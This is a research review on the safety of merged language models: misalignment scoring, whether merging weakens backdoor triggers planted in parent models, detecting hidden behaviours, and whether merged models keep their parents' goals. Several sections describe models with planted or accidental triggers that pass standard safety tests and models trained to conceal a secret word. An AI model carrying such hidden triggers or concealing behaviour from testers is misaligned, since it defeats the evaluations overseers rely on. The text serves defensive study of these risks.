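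Scores for emergent misalignment have a related weakness, because researchers such as Zhou and Rodolà leave out incoherent answers. If a misaligned parent gives 100 coherent answers, 20 of them misaligned, and merging makes 15 of those 20 incoherent, the misalignment rate falls from 20% to 5 in 85, or about 6%, even though no misaligned answer has become aligned. If merging instead makes a larger share of the aligned answers incoherent, the rate rises. Reporting the share of coherent answers beside the misalignment rate would show whether incoherence could have distorted it.

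### Behaviour that plain prompts don't reach

Ma and colleagues found that merged models with equally good scores on plain harmful prompts differed widely in how safely they responded when deliberately pressured to comply. Often this was because the chat models they were merged from already differed in the same way.

Other behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which can be a phrase or some other feature. Someone may have planted the trigger in a parent model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that triggers can be as ordinary as the current year and that models with planted triggers pass standard safety tests. Adding more test prompts won't reveal the behaviour unless at least one contains the trigger.

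Triggers can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models that misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled a coding task, and the standard questions revealed almost no misalignment even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Such triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included an unwanted persona, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The persona later appeared in some of the trained models even when the system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

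Merging can weaken planted triggers. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* and tested it mainly on BERT, a small language model that they trained to classify film reviews. They made five models with different triggers, each of which pushed the model towards a preset label. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on RoBERTa, a related model, in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. The table shows how often the triggers still worked after merging. A clean model sometimes gives the preset label by mistake, so the inherited shares are measured from that error rate as zero.

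| Merge | Weight of each triggered parent | Trigger works | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average with one clean model | 1/2 | 35–66% | 0.28–0.58 |
| BERT, average of five triggered models and one clean model | 1/6 | 4–48% | 0.00–0.15 |
| RoBERTa, average with one clean model | 1/2 | 39% | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa, DARE with one clean model | 1/2 | 43% | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa, TIES with one clean model | 1/2 | 69% | 0.68 |

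Averaging six models almost removed the triggers, even though five of the six had one. Each trigger belonged to only one parent, and merging also weakens unshared traits in other cases. Li and colleagues report that averaging protects less well when several parents share a trigger, and that it typically requires three to six models. Their own method, which takes each block of the network whole from one parent or the other, reduced the trigger's success to 12%, still about three times the clean model's rate. All of these RoBERTa merges classified ordinary reviews about as accurately as the clean model, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the trigger.

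There is less evidence from generative language models. Arora and colleagues took an instruction-following model that produced a malicious text on 98.5% of triggered prompts and merged it with a clean model, which reduced the rate to 2%. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a plain merge of a clean model and a triggered one kept the abilities of both, including the response to the trigger. Training time may explain some of the variation. In the BERT tests, a trigger still worked 67.3% of the time when the triggered parent had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean parent for three, perhaps because longer training had made the triggered parent more confident.

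Nobody can measure how much of an unknown trigger remains in a merge, because the measurement requires the trigger. Looking inside the model may provide clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a version of Llama 2 7B with a trigger related to deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first among its suspicious prompts, although none of them set off the hidden behaviour. That model was unmerged, and a merge may make the traces fainter, so searching each parent before merging seems better.

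### What to test in the parents and in the merge

Testing the parents is most useful for finding models that shouldn't go into a merge, such as the unsafe Mistral mathematics model. Averaging the log-odds of the parents' answers to individual requests also gives a rough forecast of how the merged model will answer. Testers can use the parents' training data to choose which subjects and prompt formats to test later. For example, they can ask medical questions if one parent was trained on medical data, because that parent's harmful medical answers can persist after its general misalignment has disappeared.

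Forecasts of a merged model's safety based on its parents' scores are too rough to replace testing the merged model itself. Parents with similar scores can produce quite different merges, and some merges are less safe than every parent.

A merged model needs its own safety scores, measured with the exact weights and system prompt that its users will get. The parent models should get the same plain harmful requests, and people should label a sample of every model's answers by hand to check whether the judge's errors differ between models. If 300 independent requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate on similar requests is probably below 1%, provided the judge missed none. Testers can use matched harmless requests to check whether the merged model simply refuses more, and harmless tasks that need the same skills to check whether it can still do the work. Any test under pressure should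 include the original chat model, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether merging caused a weakness or the chat model already had it.

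## Whether a merged model's goals resemble one parent's

Two models with different goals can give the same answers to every prompt in a safety test, so a merged model's scores are weak evidence of what it would pursue elsewhere. If its parents had different goals, the merged model might keep one of them, pursue a compromise, alternate between the two, or have no stable goal. Mathematically, an idealised merge should pursue a compromise, but real merges break most of the assumptions behind that result, and a rival account of fine-tuning allows for abrupt switches between goals.

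### Behaviours, dispositions and goals

Two travel assistants might be fine-tuned from one chat model, the first to find cheap options and the second to find fast ones. If the first recommends the coach from London to Paris, that is a behaviour, tied to one kind of request. If it also recommends cheap printers and cheap builders, it has a disposition, which holds across situations. Saying that it has a goal is a stronger claim, because the goal has to explain its choices in new situations, including a change of method when the usual one stops working. An assistant with the goal of saving money would recommend the flight on a day when it cost less than the coach, while one with only a habit would still recommend the coach. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes agency in similar terms, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences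 and acting to bring about the preferred states.

Broad misalignment is a disposition by this standard, since it appears on unrelated questions. It is weak evidence of a goal, because a model may praise dictators and give reckless advice without working towards anything.

Now merge the two assistants, and offer the result many new choices between a cheap slow option, an expensive fast one and something in between:

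- If it has one parent's goal, it keeps siding with the same parent wherever the two disagree.
- If it has a compromise goal, one fixed trade-off, such as £20 for each hour saved, explains its choices in travel and in other purchases.
- If it alternates, it picks the cheapest option in some conversations and the fastest in others, and seldom the one in between.
- If it has no stable goal, its choices change with the wording or go in circles, with the coach preferred to the train, the train to the flight, and the flight to the coach.

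### When the merge is an exact compromise

Developers often fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, which raises a reward $R$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to a reference model. For one prompt, parent $i$'s output distribution $\pi_i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R_i(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This expression equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from

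$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

so this distribution is the optimum. Now take the geometric mean of several parents, with mixing weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The reference model appears in every parent, and its powers add up to 1:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(y)\Big)$$

The geometric mean of the parents has the same form as a single parent, with the reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$, so it is exactly the model that training on the weighted sum of their rewards would produce. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to combine models during text generation and extends it to other penalties.

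In the travel example, suppose parent A's rewards for coach, train and flight are (3, 2, 0) and parent B's are (0, 2, 3). The reference model picks each option equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The last column shows the result if a coin flip chose one parent for each request.

| Option | Parent A | Parent B | Equal geometric mean | Coin flip between parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 70.5% | 3.5% | 27.4% | 37.0% |
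| Train | 25.9% | 25.9% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| Flight | 3.5% | 70.5% | 27.4% | 37.0% |

The merged model most often picks the train, which is neither parent's first choice. The train remains its most common pick as long as each parent has between a third and two-thirds of the weight in the merge.

Stronger training makes the compromise more surprising. With $\beta = 0.25$, each parent picks its favourite 98% of the time and the train 2% of the time, yet the equal merge picks the train 79% of the time. Testing the parents would give almost no warning of this, because each so rarely picks the train.

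A compromise goal doesn't always lead to the middle option. If the train had a reward of only 1 for each parent, the averaged rewards would be (1.5, 1, 1.5), and the merged model would pick the train 23% of the time. A test for compromise therefore has to include an option with a fairly high reward for both parents. If the parents' rewards are exact opposites, an equal merge cancels them and behaves like the reference model.

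*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* compares the two ways of combining models as if the parents were members of a group. It calls the arithmetic mean a random dictatorship, which is the coin flip in the table. It then examines when every member would do better in the group than alone, where a member's score for an outcome is the log of the probability that member gives it. Of the two, only the geometric mean allows this, and only when there are three or more possible outcomes. Even then it isn't guaranteed. In the travel example, both parents do worse in the merge than alone. Parent A's average reward is 2.64 alone, 1.73 in the merge and 1.63 under the coin flip. The framework also treats a high probability as a preference, which is questionable for language models, since a model can give a murder in a crime story a high probability without favouring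 murder.

### What real merges break

Several assumptions went into the derivation, and some of them have effects that the travel example can show.

| Assumption | How real merges break it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The parents have the same penalty | Developers train models for different lengths of time and with different strengths | Halving A's penalty doubles its influence, and coach and train tie at 45% |
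| The weights sum to 1 | Task arithmetic often adds task vectors at full strength | The rewards add up instead of averaging, and the train's share rises to 58% |
| The parents share a reference model | Some merges combine a chat model with an expert trained from the pretrained model | The merge also averages the references, which brings in preferences from neither reward |
| Averaging weights averages the logits | This holds only approximately in language models | The merge need not be the optimum for any mixture of the rewards |
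| The average covers whole answers | Models generate one word at a time | The merge can choose an opening that one parent would never have continued |

The remaining assumption is that each parent is the optimum for its reward. Training usually stops before that point, and supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward. However, any parent that gives every answer some probability is the optimum for the reward $\beta \ln(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a reward can be inferred from the parent itself. The formula then always applies to the outputs, but the inferred reward may only describe habits, including stock phrases and mistakes. It should be called a goal only if it also predicts choices in situations that were not used to infer it.

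Shi and colleagues prove that for most penalties, including this one, averaging the parents' weights isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum for the combined reward. They also trained three versions of Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When the three models counted equally, combining their outputs earned 12.8% more reward overall than merging their weights.

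### Rewarded soups

The idea of merging models trained on different rewards is older than most of the safety experiments. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed it as a cheap way to serve people with different preferences. Training a new model for every balance between two rewards is expensive, so they trained one model per reward and interpolated the weights. They hoped that each reward in the merge would be at least the weighted average of the parents' rewards:

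$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

They also hoped that no model trained directly on a mixture of the rewards would beat the merges on every reward at once.

Both hopes mostly held in their tests. They trained one LLaMA 7B summariser for completeness and another for factual accuracy. All the merges scored above the straight line between the parents and close to the models trained directly on mixtures. On a measure of the distance left to an ideal result, where lower is better, merging did worse than direct training on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

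Results above the line are also evidence against the merged model behaving like a randomly chosen parent on each request, because its average rewards would then fall exactly on the line. The model could still be switching between parents less randomly, for example by behaving like each parent on the requests that parent handles better.

The experiment that came closest to testing goals used a simulated humanoid. The risky parent earned reward only for speed, while the cautious parent also lost reward for forceful movements. Merges of the two again scored above a straight line drawn between the parents' scores, although a walker trained directly on the average of the two rewards did slightly better. Rame and colleagues tested the walkers on the task they had trained on, so the result shows a compromise in behaviour but not how a merged walker would act in a new setting. Many of their language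 rewards were also similar. For instance, the reward models for the assistant task all judged whether an answer was adequate.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) applies the same idea to value models, which predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn and steer another model's writing towards higher reward. The value models came from one checkpoint and learned different objectives, and merging them also gave trade-off curves above the straight line. A value model is closer to a stored goal than a chat model because its output is an estimate of how good something is. But the scores again came from the objectives used in training, as they did for Yang and colleagues' merges of helpful, honest and harmless models. Their benchmarks score each value separately, so a model can do well on all three and still have no consistent way of choosing when honesty would hurt someone.

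### Merged personalities

Personality traits are dispositions rather than goals, but merging them tests whether several dispositions can coexist in one model. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on dialogues showing a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They added the resulting task vectors to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2. They interviewed each merged model using a standard 44-item questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

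Single traits changed smoothly, with a correlation above 0.9 between vector strength and trait score. Agreeableness could take any value from 1.1 to 4.9. This looks like blending, but an average over many questions can change smoothly even when the answer to each question switches suddenly.

Combining five traits at once lowered the average correlation to 0.58 with plain task arithmetic, though DARE raised it to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave 0.83. When Sun and colleagues measured the wording of the models' self-descriptions, the best merging rule reached only 0.30, so a merged model's self-described personality is a poor guide to how it writes.

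The vectors also contain more than their intended traits. Subtracting a low-openness vector lowered the model's openness score from 4.24 to 3.44, when it should have raised it. The other four low-trait subtractions also lowered scores, according to Sun and colleagues' results table, although their text says the scores rose. This is probably because every vector also contains a human conversational manner, which the subtraction removes. After subtraction, the models tended to answer that an AI has no feelings.

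One merge combined an extraversion vector with a model trained to play historical characters. Before merging, the model, playing Beethoven, admitted to being shy and scored 2.4 for extraversion. Afterwards it scored 3.9, and when asked the same question it denied being shy and added, "I am a genius. I am Beethoven." The merged model got its identity from the character model and its temperament from the extraversion vector. A merged model's character may therefore resemble different parents in different respects.

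### A blend or a choice of character

Marks and colleagues describe fine-tuning in a way that makes switches more plausible. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training acts as evidence about which of them the assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have given that answer. Insecure code, for instance, is evidence that the assistant is malicious, subversive or perhaps just sarcastic. The result is a probability distribution over characters, which the conversation can shift further. Marks and colleagues don't apply the idea to merging.

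Suppose merging averages the parents' log-odds between two characters. If the parents strongly favour different characters, a small change in the mixing weight could switch the merged model from one to the other, just as it can switch the response to a single request from refusal to compliance. Within each conversation, the model would act as one character or the other. Merging the travel assistants would then give results like those in the coin-flip column, with few trains. Averaging could also promote a third character that is fairly probable under both parents, so a merge of a helpful model and a malicious one might be mainly sarcastic.

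In the comments on *the persona selection model* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, one reader objected that the persona account would have fitted the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so a model that stayed friendly after training on it would also have seemed to support the account. A co-author replied that the insecure examples look deliberate, and pointed to models trained on obsolete bird names, which began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. The critic conceded that this second result is harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance. Merging could supply one such prediction. If fine-tuning selects whole characters, the answers from a half-and-half merge should fall into two clusters rather than a single cluster of half-malicious ones.

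Nadaf's experiments give the account some support. He had an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5 14B, read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in internal activity isolates the model's representation of the speaker. Across four fields, including code and medicine, these differences occupied overlapping subspaces, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. So a general representation of a reckless speaker existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Whether it dates from pretraining is unknown, because the model had already undergone instruction training.

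Injecting this subspace into the untouched model gradually raised the share of misaligned answers, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the injection got stronger. These figures are also averages over many questions. The subspace also accounts for only part of the disposition, since blocking it in an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misaligned answers. Blocking it during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn. The block may have made the model unable to portray a bad character at all.

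A model merged from two misaligned parents keeps most of the misalignment they share. This would happen whether both parents had selected the same character or had moved in the same direction along a continuous scale. Zhou and Rodolà report the share of answers that score below an alignment cut-off, which isn't enough to tell whether the scores form one cluster or two.

### What joint training adds

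Merging two models is not always an adequate substitute for training one model on both parents' data, although the weighted-reward result would allow it. Zhou and Rodolà found a case where it fails, using activation oracles, which are adapters that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. One parent was trained to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the hidden instructions behind it. A third oracle was trained on both tasks.

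The test was to find a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had trained on. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges with various rules and weights scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge scored slightly higher than both parents but only about half as high as the joint oracle, although it kept 84% of that oracle's trained classification skill.

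To see why, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the parents' changes that came closest to the joint oracle's changes:

$$\min_{a,b}\;\big\|\Delta W_{\text{joint}} - a\,\Delta W_1 - b\,\Delta W_2\big\|^2$$

The best weighted sum accounted for 37% of the squared length in Qwen3 8B and 30% in Gemma 2 9B. Choosing separate weights for each part of the network raised this to 40% and 33%. The base model found no secret words when only the missing part was added to it. When the missing part was gradually added to the best weighted sum, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

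Zhou and Rodolà conclude that no reweighting of these parents can produce the ability. Their evidence is good but doesn't quite prove this. The final step of that gradual addition is the joint oracle itself, so full recovery there was certain in advance. Two training runs on identical data also end up with different weights, so part of the 63% may be ordinary variation between runs. Another reweighting might still produce the ability in a different way, though none of the merges they tried did.

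Nadaf's evidence that joint training on four kinds of bad data produces more misalignment than merging is mixed. Joint training raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2. The sum of four separately trained adapters raised it by 115.6, less than three of the four adapters each did alone. But the difference between joint training and merging reversed when he also counted changes in the log-probability of aligned answers. The jointly trained model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, which was not reliably more than the 15.4% average for models trained on one kind of data each.

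These results suggest that a merged model may lack goals that training on the combined data would have produced. Finding no problem in the merged model is therefore poor evidence that the combined data is harmless, and a bad result from joint training doesn't show that the merged model has the same problem.

### Goals that nobody has measured

No published experiment on merged language models appears to have measured a goal in the sense used here. The misalignment studies count malicious answers to short questions, the personality study relies on interviews and self-descriptions, and the rewarded-soup experiments score models on the rewards used in training. None of them tests whether a merged model finds another way to reach the same end when circumstances change.

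Marks and colleagues describe a test that could be adapted to merged models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task the model tends to choose, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The test doesn't rely on the model describing its own preferences, and it reveals a preference even when the model is writing the user's words instead of the assistant's.

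Researchers could test merging by training two parents to favour different tasks, confirming that each one biases the coin towards its own task, and repeating the test on merges at several mixing weights. A third task that both parents like moderately would help to distinguish a compromise between the parents' preferences from picking one parent's preference at random. Even a clear result would show only a preference between outcomes. Showing a goal would require longer tasks in which the merged model has to give up a familiar method to get what one of its parents was trained to seek.
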